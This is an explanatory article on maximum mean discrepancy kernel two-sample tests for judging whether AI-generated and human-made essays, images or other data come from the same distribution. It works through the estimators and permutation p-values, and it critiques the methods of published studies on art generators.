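# Maximum mean discrepancy tests for comparing AI-generated and human data

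## What does it mean to test whether human and AI-generated data differ?

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test is a statistical test of whether two samples could have come from the same source. The user supplies the samples and a way of scoring how similar any two items are, and the test assesses whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gave the method its standard form. One of its motivating examples is two laboratories that measure gene activity in the same type of tissue and need to know whether they can safely pool their results. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) applies MMD tests to data from different points in time.

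Generated text and images raise a similar problem. For example, an image model may generate pictures in the style of the Impressionists, and someone may want to know whether its output as a whole differs from the painters' own work. Mukherjee and Chang applied the MMD test to this problem in *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025), with intellectual property law in mind, and extended the work to text and newer image models in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026).

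### Samples, distributions and errors

Suppose a school collects 200 essays by its students and has a language model write 200 more on the same prompts. Each set of 200 is a sample from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every essay that the source might produce. We can't observe either distribution directly, only samples that vary. The students would have written different essays on another day, and the model writes a new essay each time. A two-sample test uses the two samples to judge whether the distributions differ.

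The hypothesis being tested, called the null hypothesis, is that the students' distribution P and the model's distribution Q are identical. The alternative, P ≠ Q, is extremely broad and includes differences that no teacher would care about. The model's essays might be longer than the students', or all of one length, or they might open with the same phrase one time in ten. This is why the students and the model are given the same prompts in the example. If the students wrote about football and the model about tax, the test could reject the null hypothesis because of topic alone.

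The test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number exceeds a threshold. Two samples from the same source never match perfectly, so the statistic will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance. This is called a false positive, or Type I error. Before running the test, the user must set the level, alpha, which is the highest false-positive rate they will accept. If a school repeatedly compared new batches of essays from the same student body at a level of 0.01, it should reject the null hypothesis in no more than about one comparison in a hundred. A test is calibrated if its actual false-positive rate is no higher than the level. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the usual rule for the threshold, which is the value that the statistic would exceed only a fraction alpha of the time if the null hypothesis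 were true.

The opposite mistake is failing to reject when the distributions differ. Power is the probability of avoiding this mistake for a given difference and sample size. With 200 essays from each side, a test might nearly always detect a model whose essays are all exactly 500 words long, but nearly always miss one that uses slightly too many semicolons. Gretton and colleagues point out that even a test whose errors vanish with unlimited data has no guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. If the school's test fails to reject, there may still be a difference that 2,000 essays would have revealed.

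The comparison assumes that the items in each sample are independent draws from its source. Twenty essays from each of ten students carry less information than one essay from each of 200 students. If someone keeps only the best of five AI outputs for each prompt, the sample reflects that person's choices as well as the model.

A computer cannot subtract one essay from another, so an encoder, usually a neural network, first converts each essay into a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding. Essays with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. A kernel then takes two embeddings and returns a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, gives identical embeddings a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. Its bandwidth sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The MMD statistic compares the average similarity within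 the two groups with the average similarity between them.

### Detecting, scoring and testing

"Telling AI work from human work" can mean several jobs, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

Detection means deciding whether a single item, such as a student's essay, was made by a machine. In *ArtBrain*, Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to do this for pictures, using labelled human and AI-generated art. It identified AI-generated images with about 99% accuracy. Fifty people who tried the same task managed about 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

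A two-sample test compares whole samples and does not classify individual pictures or essays. Suppose students write essays of anywhere from 300 to 700 words, while a model's essays always run between 480 and 520. A single 500-word essay is weak evidence of its source, since plenty of students write 500 words, but two hundred essays that all fall in the narrower range differ clearly from a typical set of student essays. Judges can therefore do badly on individual items even when the two sources differ a great deal. But if a detector beats chance on new items, that is evidence that the distributions differ.

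Developers of image generators commonly measure how close their output comes to real pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Both compare the features that a neural network extracts from a set of real images with those it extracts from a set of generated ones, and lower scores are better. Unlike detection, these scores concern whole distributions. But Mukherjee and Chang object that developers use them uncalibrated, with no p-value (the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed). An FID of 10 is better than an FID of 20, but a court or a researcher can't tell from those two numbers whether either is larger than chance would produce.

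A test therefore differs from a score in having a threshold, though both can use the same quantity. KID, for example, is an estimate of squared MMD with a polynomial kernel, and one could turn it into a test by working out how it behaves when both sets of images come from the same source. But a p-value is a poor measure of how *large* a difference is, so a developer choosing between two generators may well want the score.

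Embedding all the essays and reporting the average similarity between model and student essays, or the similarity of the closest match, does not settle whether the distributions are the same. If students write very varied essays, a student essay and a model essay picked at random will usually look dissimilar even when P = Q, because two random student essays would look just as dissimilar. The closest match can only get closer as the samples grow, whatever the distributions are. A model that only copied the same ten student essays would score perfectly on closest matches, though its distribution would be far too narrow. Mukherjee and Chang add that such summaries lack a null model, meaning an account of the values to expect when nothing differs. This seems a fair complaint about practice, but an analyst could build a null model for an average by reshuffling the human and AI labels. Reshuffling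 would not restore the information lost by averaging. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this loss with a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two have equal means and equal variances, so comparing either finds no difference between them, even though the distributions are different.

Closest matches are still the right tool for the narrower task of finding individual copies. A model that reproduces one training image in a thousand could pass or fail a two-sample test for reasons unrelated to the copying, so Mukherjee and Chang recommend a separate search for copies.

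A kernel statistic suits data like these because it requires few assumptions about them. Many textbook tests compare one feature, such as the mean, or assume that the data follow a known distribution, but the distribution of essays is unknown. Estimating it directly is also impractical. Cutting each dimension of a 384-number embedding in half gives 2<sup>384</sup> boxes, far more than the school's 400 essays could fill. The kernel approach skips that step and works only with similarities between pairs, of which 400 essays give 79,800. As *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains, the kernel lets the analyst represent each distribution, over data of any type, as a single point in an abstract space, and MMD is the distance between the two points. With a Gaussian kernel, that distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the kernel is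 called "characteristic". Gretton and colleagues found that their tests did well on high-dimensional data with small samples, and they also applied them to graphs, for which no earlier two-sample test existed.

High dimension can still cause problems because points in a space of a thousand dimensions tend to lie far apart, which can make distances less informative. Mukherjee and Chang give this as a reason for shortening their embeddings before testing.

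### Two studies of digits, patents and art

Mukherjee and Chang test the "stochastic parrot" critique, which holds that generative models merely stitch together patterns from their training data. They reason that the output of such a model would, as a group, look like existing human work, whereas a model that does something else would produce a different distribution. The null hypothesis in their art comparisons is therefore that human and AI-generated works have the same distribution. They could not see the generators' training data, so they used a curated set of human paintings as a proxy for it (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026).

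Much of the data in the two papers is not AI-generated. Handwritten digits and patent abstracts serve as trial cases, where the analyst already knows which groups should differ.

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. The encoder is LeNet-5, a compact neural network for recognising digits. The two researchers trained it on 60,000 of the images, ran the remaining 10,000 through it, and used the 84 numbers in its second-to-last layer as each image's embedding. They then compared each digit with every other digit, and with itself as a control. The setting is about as favourable as one could design, because the encoder has learned to separate the classes being compared.

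The patent abstracts appear only in the 2026 paper. Mukherjee and Chang drew 1,000 abstracts from each of three sections of the International Patent Classification: A (human necessities, such as food and farming), C (chemistry) and H (electricity). They deleted the header lines that would have revealed the section. Their encoder was GIST-small, a general-purpose text model not trained for this comparison.

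For art, both papers use AI-ArtBench, which Rammuni Silva and colleagues assembled for their detector. It holds 185,015 images in ten styles, from Renaissance to Surrealism. The 60,000 human works, 6,000 per style, come from ArtBench-10, which Liao, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *The ArtBench Dataset*. Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion generated the other 125,015. (The 2025 paper follows the dataset in calling Stable Diffusion "Standard Diffusion".) The encoder is the ViT-H-14-quickgelu version of CLIP (ViT-H-14 for short), a model trained on image-text pairs to match pictures with descriptions.

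The human and Latent Diffusion images in the dataset are 256 by 256 pixels, and the Stable Diffusion images are 768 by 768. A two-sample test does not separate artistic differences from other differences, so any trace of resolution that remains in the embedding becomes part of the comparison.

Mukherjee and Chang also grouped the pictures differently in their 2025 and 2026 papers. In 2025 they pooled all ten styles and compared 400 images per source. In 2026 they took 250 images per style from each source and made the main comparisons within a style, so human Baroque was compared with generated Baroque. They also added three later generators (Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX and FLUX-Krea) and compared 200 of Monet's *Water Lilies* with 200 images from each of five generators, all generated from the same prompt.

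The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled sample. UMAP is an algorithm designed to reduce the number of dimensions in embeddings while keeping neighbouring points together. A permutation is one random reshuffling of the group labels, and the test uses many permutations to set its threshold.

| Setting | Mukherjee and Chang, 2025 | Mukherjee and Chang, 2026 |
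|---|---|---|
| Data | Digits, art | Digits, patent abstracts, art |
| Numbers per embedding | 84 (digits), 1,024 (art) | 84 (digits), 384 (patents), 1,024 (art) |
| Shortening | None | UMAP to 64 numbers (digits, art) |
| Kernel and bandwidth | Gaussian, median heuristic | Gaussian, median heuristic |
| Level | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Permutations per test | 1,000 (digits), 2,500 (art) | 500 |
| Largest digit groups | 400 per group | 500 per group |
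| Repeated small-sample trials on digits | 100 per size, 4 to 24 items per group | 500 per size, 3 to 10 items per group |

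## How is the maximum mean discrepancy computed from two samples?

Suppose the school wants to compare its 200 student essays with the 200 model-written essays without deciding in advance what to look for. It could compare their average lengths, but the essays might differ in other ways, so it would try other measurements too. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any measurement in a chosen class.

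In symbols, let f be a measurement, meaning a function that assigns a number to each essay's embedding, and let F be the class of functions allowed. Then

MMD(P, Q) = sup<sub>f in F</sub> ( E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] )

where x is a random draw from P, y is a random draw from Q, and E stands for the average over the whole distribution. "Sup" means the largest value (strictly, the smallest number that no value exceeds). The statistic dates from 2006, when Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues used it to combine biological data sets. The 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues brought the theory together.

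### Choosing the class of functions

The class of all bounded continuous functions is too large to use as F with finite samples, although equal averages across it would imply identical distributions. As long as no student essay has exactly the same embedding as a model essay, some function in this class equals 1 on all the student essays and −1 on all the model essays. The averages then differ by 2, and would even if students had written all 400 essays. Gretton and colleagues therefore want a class large enough to reveal any difference between distributions, but small enough that the sample value converges quickly to the true one.

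Several well-known distances come from different choices of F. Functions that never change faster than a fixed rate give the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, and step functions give the Kolmogorov distance. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, point out that estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge slowly when the data have many dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, the rate at which MMD estimates converge does not depend on the dimension, which is useful for CLIP embeddings of 1,024 numbers. This rate only describes the error of the estimate, so the distance itself may still be too small to detect.

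For MMD, the functions come from the kernel. Each essay z defines a function of t, its similarity k(z, t) to any possible essay t. With a Gaussian kernel, this function is a bump centred on z. Sums of bumps at different points, with positive or negative weights, and the limits of these sums make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space in which functions have lengths and angles much as arrows on paper do. If a function has weights a<sub>i</sub> on bumps at points z<sub>i</sub>, its squared length, or squared norm, is the sum of a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>k(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) over all i and j. The class F is the unit ball of this space, the set of all functions with a norm of at most 1.

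Limiting the norm rules out abrupt changes. With a Gaussian kernel, the values of a function in the unit ball at two points can differ by at most √(2 − 2k), where k is the similarity of the points. With a bandwidth of 1, this limit is about 0.1 for points 0.1 apart and never more than 1.41 at any distance. The class therefore excludes the function that separates the two sets of essays by jumping between 1 and −1.

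The RKHS also makes the search over functions easy. It has the "reproducing" property that f(x), the value of f at a point, equals the inner product (a generalised dot product) of f with the bump at that point. Averaging over x, the mean of f under P is the inner product of f with the average bump. This average bump is the kernel mean of P, written μ<sub>P</sub>, and its value at t is the average similarity between t and a random item from P. The difference in means is then the inner product of f with μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>. Among functions of norm at most 1, that inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>, and its value is then the norm of the difference:

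MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>‖

To compute MMD, the analyst needs only the distance between the two samples' kernel means and doesn't have to search through infinitely many functions. With a Gaussian kernel, the kernel mean of a sample is, up to a constant, a smoothed version of the data's histogram. In 1994, Anderson and colleagues based a two-sample test on the distance between smoothed densities, and Gretton and colleagues show that this statistic is a special case of MMD.

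### The witness function

The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. It is proportional to μ<sub>P</sub>(t) − μ<sub>Q</sub>(t), so one can estimate it at any essay t as the average similarity of t to the student essays minus its average similarity to the model essays. It is positive where student essays are more concentrated and negative where model essays are.

Gretton and colleagues plot this function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances, using 20,000 draws and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5. The curve is negative at the centre and in both tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between. It follows the difference between the two densities as closely as the smoothness limit allows. The sign depends only on the order of subtraction, so it can differ between plots. Their earlier technical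 report, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008), shows the same comparison with the sign reversed.

The witness function is useful because MMD is a single number and doesn't show how the samples differ. The school could sort all 400 essays by their witness values and read the twenty at each end. If the lowest values all belong to tidy five-paragraph essays, that is a good clue to what sets the model apart, but only a clue, because the school would be interpreting the same data that produced the ranking.

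### Estimating the distance

Squaring the distance between the kernel means and multiplying out gives three averages:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent draws from P, and y and y′ are two independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The formula is still standard. For example, *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) uses it in reinforcement learning to compare distributions of future rewards.

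With m items from P and n from Q, the usual estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different items:

MMD²<sub>u</sub> = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> k(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) − [2/(mn)] Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)

This estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated samples equals the true squared MMD. Mukherjee and Chang use it in their digit and art comparisons.

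Suppose the two samples are X = {0, 1} and Y = {2, 3}, and the kernel is the Gaussian k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²) with σ = 1. Points at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.607, points at distance 2 have 0.135, and points at distance 3 have 0.011.

- Within X there is one pair, 0 and 1, with similarity 0.607.
- Within Y there is one pair, 2 and 3, also with similarity 0.607.
- Between the groups there are four pairs, with similarities 0.135 (0 and 2), 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.607 (1 and 2) and 0.135 (1 and 3). Their mean is 0.222.

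The unbiased squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.769 before rounding.

Swapping the two middle points gives X = {0, 2} and Y = {1, 3}. The similarity within each group falls to 0.135, the mean similarity between the groups rises to 0.458, and the estimate is −0.645. The estimate can be negative even though a squared distance can't be. When P = Q, the true value is zero, so the estimate must sometimes fall below zero to offset the times it is above. A negative value is no cause for concern, since it means that the items happened to be more similar across the groups than within them.

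The biased estimate also counts each item's similarity to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. In the original example, the average within each group is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the squared MMD is 1.162. This estimate is never negative, because it is the squared distance between the kernel means of the two samples. For the swapped points it gives 0.220, while the unbiased estimate gives −0.645.

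The witness function connects this number to the original definition. Before scaling, its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.73, 0.43, −0.43 and −0.73. Its averages over X and Y differ by 1.162, the biased squared MMD. Dividing the function by its norm, 1.078, puts it in the unit ball. The averages then differ by 1.078, which is the square root of 1.162 and the largest difference any function in the class can achieve on these four points.

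Statisticians call averages over distinct items U-statistics, and the versions that include self-pairs V-statistics. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives sample variance, computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1, as an example of a V-statistic. That variance is slightly too low on average, whereas the biased squared MMD is too high. If P = Q and both groups have m items, the average biased squared MMD under a Gaussian kernel is (2/m)(1 − s), where s is the average similarity of two random items. With s = 0.6, this is 0.16 for five items per group and 0.004 for 200. Someone who reads the biased value as a measure of distance could therefore mistake the effect of a small sample for a real difference.

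The choice between the biased and unbiased estimators matters much less for testing. When the groups are equal in size and the threshold comes from shuffling the labels, both estimators rank the shuffles in the same order, so they lead to the same decision. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) treats them as nearly interchangeable. Debes and Tuytelaars say the biased estimator is the common choice in distributional reinforcement learning.

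A second unbiased estimate, for groups of equal size, matches each x<sub>i</sub> with a y<sub>i</sub> and leaves out the similarities within these pairs. For {0, 1} and {2, 3}, matched in that order, it gives 0.595 instead of 0.769. It gives 0.942 if the order of Y is reversed. The gap is negligible with hundreds of items, but on small samples two programs that both report an "unbiased squared MMD" can disagree without either having a bug.

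### Characteristic kernels

MMD can detect a difference between two distributions only if their kernel means differ. With a characteristic kernel, different distributions always have different kernel means, so MMD is a metric (*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, 2026).

The linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy for single numbers, fails this condition. The average of xx′ over independent draws x and x′ from P is the square of P's mean, and the other two terms simplify in the same way, so the squared MMD is (mean of P − mean of Q)². Suppose every model essay has 500 words, while half the student essays have 300 and half have 700. Both means are 500, so a linear kernel applied to length gives a distance of zero. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but it can't separate the Gaussian and Laplace distributions in the example above. A polynomial kernel, such as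 the one in KID, compares only moments up to its degree (the mean is the first moment, and the variance depends on the first two).

Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain why MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Any distribution can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, much as a sound can, and two distributions with the same breakdown are identical. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two breakdowns at each frequency. The weights come from the kernel's breakdown into waves. The Gaussian kernel has a positive weight at every frequency, so any difference between the distributions makes MMD greater than zero.

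Some of the weights are tiny, however. With a bandwidth of 1, a ripple in the density that repeats every 4 units gets about 0.29 times the weight of the slowest waves, and one that repeats every unit gets about three billionths. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for any kernel of this kind, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. These distributions differ only in fine detail, which the kernel smooths away. Changing the bandwidth changes which details the kernel removes.

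A characteristic kernel therefore doesn't guarantee any power with 200 essays. Gretton and colleagues show why no two-sample test can have such a guarantee at a fixed sample size. Suppose a "model" has a bank of 40,000 student essays, drawn at random from the same source as the school's own, and produces each new essay by copying one at random from the bank. Its distribution Q differs from P because it can only produce those 40,000 essays. But 200 copies will include no repeats about 61% of the time (the paper gives a lower bound of 63%, which is slightly too high for samples of this size). When there are no repeats, the copies are 200 fresh student essays, and no test could distinguish them from the school's own. A larger bank makes detection even harder.

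The guarantee also applies only to the distributions of embeddings. If the encoder gives two different essays the same embedding, no kernel on those embeddings can separate them.

### Why values under different kernels are not comparable

Multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies each of the three averages, and therefore the squared MMD, by that constant. For the four points, multiplying the Gaussian kernel by ten raises the squared MMD from 0.769 to 7.69. This doesn't strengthen the evidence against the null hypothesis, because the test's threshold grows by the same factor. Switching to a different kernel changes the value less predictably, as the table shows for X = {0, 1} and Y = {2, 3}.

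| Kernel | Similarity within X | Similarity within Y | Mean similarity between groups | Unbiased squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.769 |
| 10 × Gaussian, σ = 1 | 6.07 | 6.07 | 2.22 | 7.69 |
| Linear, xy | 0 | 6 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Distance-induced, ½(\|x\| + \|y\| − \|x − y\|) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minus the distance, −\|x − y\| | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The last two rows relate to the energy distance, which statisticians developed separately in the early 2000s. It is twice the average distance between the groups, minus the average distance within each group, and it needs no bandwidth. For the four points it is 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2. Its connection with kernel tests was an open question until Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that it is exactly twice the squared MMD under the distance-induced kernel, in *Equivalence of distance-based and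 RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012). They also found that the ordinary energy distance belongs to a larger family, and that other members can give more powerful tests.

Debes and Tuytelaars list a kernel that is the negative of the distance raised to a power. When the power is 1, the squared MMD equals the energy distance, without the factor of two. Two researchers could therefore apply the same method to the same data, and one could report a value of 1 and the other a value of 2.

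The true squared MMD under a Gaussian kernel always lies between 0 and 2, but its value depends on the bandwidth. An analyst who sets the bandwidth to the median distance, and recomputes it for every pair of samples, is using a slightly different kernel each time. To show that one image generator is further from human art than another, both distances must be computed with the same kernel, bandwidth and encoder. Even then, a small gap between the two estimates may be due to chance.

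### The cost of computing it

Both the biased and the unbiased estimates require the similarity of every pair of items, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) gives it as proportional to N²d, where N is the total number of items and d is the number of values in each embedding. A computer can easily handle the school's 79,800 pairs, and it can store the similarities and reuse them whenever it shuffles the labels. All 185,015 images in AI-ArtBench would make about 17 billion pairs. Random Fourier features reduce the computation by approximating the kernel with a limited number of randomly chosen waves.

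Gretton and colleagues offer a simpler method, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size. It takes two new items from each group at a time, computes k(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) + k(y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) − k(x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) − k(x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>), and averages the results. This average is an unbiased estimate of squared MMD. For the school's essays, the method needs 400 similarities instead of 79,800. It also suits data that arrive in a stream, because the program can discard each item after using it.

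The shortcut gives a noisier estimate. When P = Q, the random variation in the full unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while that of the shortcut shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the variation a hundred times smaller for the full estimate but only ten times smaller for the shortcut. Gretton and colleagues find that the shortcut can still reach a given power with less computation overall, provided there is plenty of extra data. An image generator can produce more images on demand, but the supply of Monet paintings is fixed, so the full calculation is the better choice for comparing 200 paintings with 200 generated images.

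## How does shuffling the labels turn the discrepancy into a p-value?

Suppose the school compares its 200 student essays with 200 model essays and gets an unbiased squared MMD of 0.01. To judge whether that is large, it needs to know what values the statistic would take if students had written all 400 essays. Printed tables list such values for a t-test, but no table exists for MMD because the values depend on both the essays and the kernel.

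### Why there is no standard threshold

Gretton and colleagues derive the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis for large samples. With m items in each group, it is approximately

MMD²<sub>u</sub> ≈ (2/m) Σ<sub>l</sub> λ<sub>l</sub>(χ²<sub>l</sub> − 1)

Each χ²<sub>l</sub> is the square of an independent standard normal variable. The weights λ<sub>l</sub> are the eigenvalues of the kernel after subtracting the kernel mean. They measure how much the data vary along separate directions, much like the variances in a principal component analysis, and they depend on the kernel and the unknown distribution P.

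The weights can greatly affect the threshold. For example, two schools could have the same average similarity between random pairs of essays, 0.6 under a Gaussian kernel. At the first school, all essays belong to two equally common types, which gives a single weight of 0.4. At the second, they belong to 101 equally common types, all equally unlike one another, which gives 100 weights of 0.004. With 200 essays per group and a level of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.023 at the first school and 0.0014 at the second, so a value of 0.01 would be unremarkable at the first but overwhelming evidence of a difference at the second.

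Gretton and colleagues give thresholds that are valid for any data, but these are very conservative. At a level of 0.01, with a Gaussian kernel and 200 items per group, the better of their two thresholds requires a biased squared MMD of at least 0.163. With 16 items or fewer per group, the threshold exceeds the statistic's maximum, so the test can't reject. They also approximate the null distribution by fitting standard curves to its estimated moments. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, object that such approximations often lack guarantees of accuracy.

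### The permutation test

A permutation test gets its threshold from the data at hand. For the school, it works as follows:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the student and model essays.
2. Pool all 400 essays and remove the labels.
3. Assign 200 "student" labels and 200 "model" labels at random.
4. Compute the squared MMD again with the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of R times, for example 500.
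6. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1).

The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the embeddings. It doesn't change the bandwidth either, because the median distance in the pooled sample doesn't depend on the labels. The program can therefore reuse the stored similarities for every shuffle.

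The earlier example has only four points, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so we can try every split. There are six ways to label two of them X and two Y, but swapping the names of the groups doesn't change the statistic, so only three splits are distinct.

| Split | Similarity within each group | Mean similarity between groups | Unbiased squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (original) | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.769 |
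| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 and 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.124 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 and 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.645 |

The original split has the highest value of the three, so its p-value is 1/3. This is the lowest p-value possible with two items per group, however far apart the groups are. To reject at the 0.01 level, the test needs at least five items per group. The three values add up to zero, apart from rounding. This happens with any pool when the groups are equal in size, because every pair of items ends up in the same group equally often across the splits.

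### Why shuffling controls false positives

If P = Q and all 400 essays are independent draws, then they all come from a single distribution. The data are therefore exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

The proof starts with a fixed pool and a list of the statistic's values for every possible labelling. Under the null hypothesis, each labelling was equally likely to be the real one. The test rejects only if the real labelling's value is in the top fraction α of the list. At most a fraction α of the labellings can be there, so the probability of rejecting is at most α for this pool. This holds for every pool, so the overall false-positive rate is also at most α.

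As Mukherjee and Chang point out in their 2026 paper, this argument doesn't depend on the sample size, the kernel or the encoder. They add that a crude embedding may reduce the test's power but can't make it reject too often.

The full list for 400 essays would have about 10<sup>119</sup> entries, so the analyst draws a random sample of labellings instead. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that the guarantee still holds if the original labelling is added to the sample. With 500 shuffles there are then 501 values, and under the null hypothesis the probability that the original value is among the five largest is at most 5/501, or just under 0.01.

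The proof that the p-value is valid requires the permitted shuffles to form a mathematical group. This means that applying one permitted shuffle after another must give a permitted shuffle, and so must undoing one. Some researchers have broken this condition by using only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes exactly half its items from each old group. This excludes the lopsided splits that random labels sometimes produce, so the shuffled values come out too low and the original value looks more extreme than it is.

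The other requirement is that the analyst chooses the encoder, kernel and bandwidth without using the labels. UMAP meets this requirement if the analyst fits it to the pooled items without their labels. Fitting it to the human images alone could make the two groups look different even if P = Q. The guarantee also fails if the analyst picks the kernel that best separates the two samples and then tests on those samples as if the kernel had been fixed in advance.

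### Why the p-value includes an extra one

The p-value from the full list can't be zero, because the original labelling is always on that list. Dividing b by R, without the added ones, gives an unbiased estimate of this p-value, but the estimate is zero whenever no shuffled value reaches the original.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that if the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R. With 100 shuffles and a level of 0.01, a test that uses b/R as the p-value rejects when b is 0 or 1. This happens with probability 2/101, about twice the level. Using (b + 1)/(R + 1) instead removes the excess.

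The error matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them.

In their 2025 paper, Mukherjee and Chang use b/R. They report p < 0.0001 for every pair of different digits, based on 1,000 shuffles, and for all three art comparisons, based on 2,500. The smallest p-values they can support are 1/1,001 (about 0.001) with 1,000 shuffles and 1/2,501 (about 0.0004) with 2,500. A p-value below 0.0001 needs at least 10,000 shuffles. Presumably the program returned zeros, which the paper reported as "< 0.0001". The true p-values could well be that small, but there were too few shuffles to show it. If a true p-value were 0.001, there would still be a 37% chance that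 none of 1,000 shuffles reached the original value.

This mistake probably didn't change any of the paper's decisions. The code rejects only when b/R is strictly below 0.01, so with 1,000 shuffles b must be 9 or less. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of that is 10/1,001, just under the 0.01 level. With 2,500 shuffles, the probability of rejecting is also just under 0.01.

It would matter to someone correcting for the number of comparisons. There are 45 pairs of different digits. To keep the chance of any false positive among them below 0.01, the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, requires each p-value to be no higher than 0.01/45, or about 0.0002. That takes at least 4,499 shuffles per pair.

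The 2025 paper also describes two rejection rules as equivalent when they aren't. The first rejects if the p-value is below 0.01, and the second rejects if the statistic falls outside the middle 99% of the shuffled values. That interval leaves out 0.5% at each end, so if the p-value were 0.007, the first rule would reject and the second would not. The second rule would also reject if the statistic were unusually low, but that would mean the two groups were more alike than expected by chance, which is no evidence that P and Q differ. The published code uses the p-value for its decisions, so again the problem is mainly in the description.

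Mukherjee and Chang corrected both points in 2026. The newer algorithm adds one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, for which they cite Phipson and Smyth, and rejects only when the discrepancy is high. They also present a threshold computed from the shuffled values alone as an equivalent rule, but the two rules differ slightly. With 500 shuffles, the threshold allows a false-positive rate of 6/501, or 1.2%, while the p-value rule keeps it at 5/501. Including the original value when computing the threshold would fix this.

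With the correct formula, using few shuffles doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it makes the estimated p-value noisier. If the true p-value is 0.01, 500 shuffles will typically give an estimate between 0.004 and 0.02, so two analysts with different random seeds may reach opposite decisions. With 10,000 shuffles, the estimate will usually be within 0.002 of the true value.

### When the labels are not exchangeable

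The proof was for essays drawn independently. Suppose instead that ten students wrote 20 essays each for one group, and ten other students from the same school wrote the 200 essays in the other. Both groups come from the same source, so the test should rarely reject. But essays by one student tend to resemble each other. Say their average similarity is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for essays by different students.

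Under the original labels, each student's essays are all in one group, so about 10% of the pairs within a group share an author, while none of the pairs between groups do. This alone gives an expected squared MMD of about 0.019. Shuffling individual essays scatters each student's work across both groups, so the shuffled values average zero. At the two imaginary schools above, the thresholds were 0.023 and 0.0014, so a bias of 0.019 could easily produce a false positive, and using more shuffles would not fix this.

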